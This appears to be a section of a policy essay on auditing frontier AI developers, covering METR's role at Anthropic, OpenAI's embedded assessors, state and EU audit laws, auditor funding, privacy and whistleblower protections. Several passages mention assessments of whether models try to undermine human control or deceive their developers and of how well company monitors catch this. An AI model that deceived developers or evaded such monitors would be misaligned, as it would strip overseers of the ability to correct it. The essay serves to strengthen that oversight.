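METR drew on the private report and extensive internal data when it questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without this deeper access could hardly have reached that disagreement.

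In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it was too small, too close to the company socially, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

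He wrote this a month before the October terms, and METR has since published a finding unfavorable to Anthropic. But his point about authority still stands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic has no legal obligation to keep METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. The table compares two of the new arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

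| Assessor | Staff and time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
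| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and has tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own access, which *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as not comparable to an employee's.

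The two groups have published the restrictions on their work in unusual detail. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the assessor's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. If OpenAI had redacted an assessor's findings and no one had been allowed to mention it, a report missing those findings would have looked like one that found no problems.

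The rules on talking to staff are more troubling. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

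In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

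The scope of the assessments leaves a larger gap for anyone interested in how OpenAI treats its customers. OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That is a sensible priority after the attack on Hugging Face, and it covers some of the company's conduct as well as its models. But none of the announced assessments covers resale contracts, banned accounts, police referrals or advertising, so an assessor could spend four months at OpenAI without reading an enforcement file.

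### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires an independent audit every year starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. If auditors mainly check compliance with frameworks for catastrophic risk, as the SB 53 model suggests, the audit could leave out how a developer handles fraud. A legal duty would still improve on the current arrangements, because a company couldn't cancel the audit after a bad year.

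The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. It covers services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The auditor checks whether the platform meets each of its legal duties, including how it assesses risks and handles illegal content. The platform must respond to any recommendations and publish the report, though it can remove confidential information first. The first reports came out in late 2024, and auditors found breaches of individual duties at several platforms. Companies can therefore publish an outsider's criticism of their conduct without revealing their users' messages.

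The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society. They can ask questions that an auditor following a checklist wouldn't. But companies don't always provide the access the Act requires. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

ChatGPT's search feature is large enough for these rules. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. But the audit is required only after the Commission designates a service, and in late 2025 it was still assessing whether to designate this one. If a designation covered only search, the auditor might never see how OpenAI handles threats that users make in ordinary conversations.

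Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams would have the public authority METR lacks, but they would need expertise comparable to METR's.

### Paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. This arrangement works for a six-week pilot but would be hard to repeat every year at a dozen companies.

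Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves much more money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

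Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would make people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Such moves are common in this small field. Dean Ball, who co-wrote their proposal and advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. The simplest way would be for a regulator to choose the auditor and bill the developer. New York already plans to charge developers for its new oversight office.

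### Privacy and trade secrets

Enforcement files contain some of the worst things people have typed, and an audit would show them to another stranger. Sampling limits the intrusion, because the auditor would read only 299 of the roughly 130,000 files Alder produces in a quarter. She could read them on Alder's premises with the names removed, although the content of a message can still identify its writer. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarize material too sensitive to share. That would protect some people's privacy, but a summary could also omit the sentence a reviewer had overlooked.

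Anthropic's large redactions in November show that the public may learn little when a company protects trade secrets by sharing the details only with trusted outsiders. But Anthropic was protecting information about how quickly it develops models. Enforcement figures are less sensitive, so an auditor of deployment conduct should be able to publish more of the evidence than METR did.

### Box-ticking and the shortage of auditors

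An audit that only confirms that Alder has a written procedure for flags is inadequate. Checking whether reviewers followed the procedure is better, but can still be too narrow if the auditor doesn't also question the procedure itself. OpenAI says its staff applied the threshold in force in June 2025 when they decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar to the police. An auditor who checked only compliance with that threshold would have passed the decision.

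Martino Lena makes the general point that adding experts doesn't help much if they still grade companies against standards the companies wrote. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and want a public body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for US accounting firms. Inspections would help with careless auditing but wouldn't settle the political question of how much privacy to give up for a better chance of catching a killer.

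There are also too few people who can judge whether a model is deceiving its developer, and METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But an audit of deployment conduct needs fewer such specialists than an audit of alignment. Accountants already know how to match contracts with bills, check the dates on approvals and draw a random sample. They could start on much of Alder's table now and bring in specialists for the filter.

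### Protection for testers and whistleblowers

Outside testers can check some conduct without being invited, for example by opening accounts and seeing what gets them banned. This usually breaks the usage policy, and many developers' contracts contain clauses that could be used against testers. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for good-faith safety research and audits, on condition that testers follow established practices. Without conditions, a fraudster caught by Alder could claim the protection by calling himself a researcher. People injured by a reckless test should also remain free to sue.

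Employees need protection for a different reason: they know what the records omit. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report her own manager is unlikely to go ahead under those terms. Contractors are even more exposed, because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover them.

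A better rule would let anyone who works on a service speak to the auditor in private, with legal protection against retaliation. The auditor would treat these accounts as leads and check them against records, because employees can be mistaken or hold grudges. If a reviewer told her that Alder had removed 150 files before the audit, she could compare the list with an old backup. Without that tip, she would be unlikely to think of doing so after reading 299 clean files.
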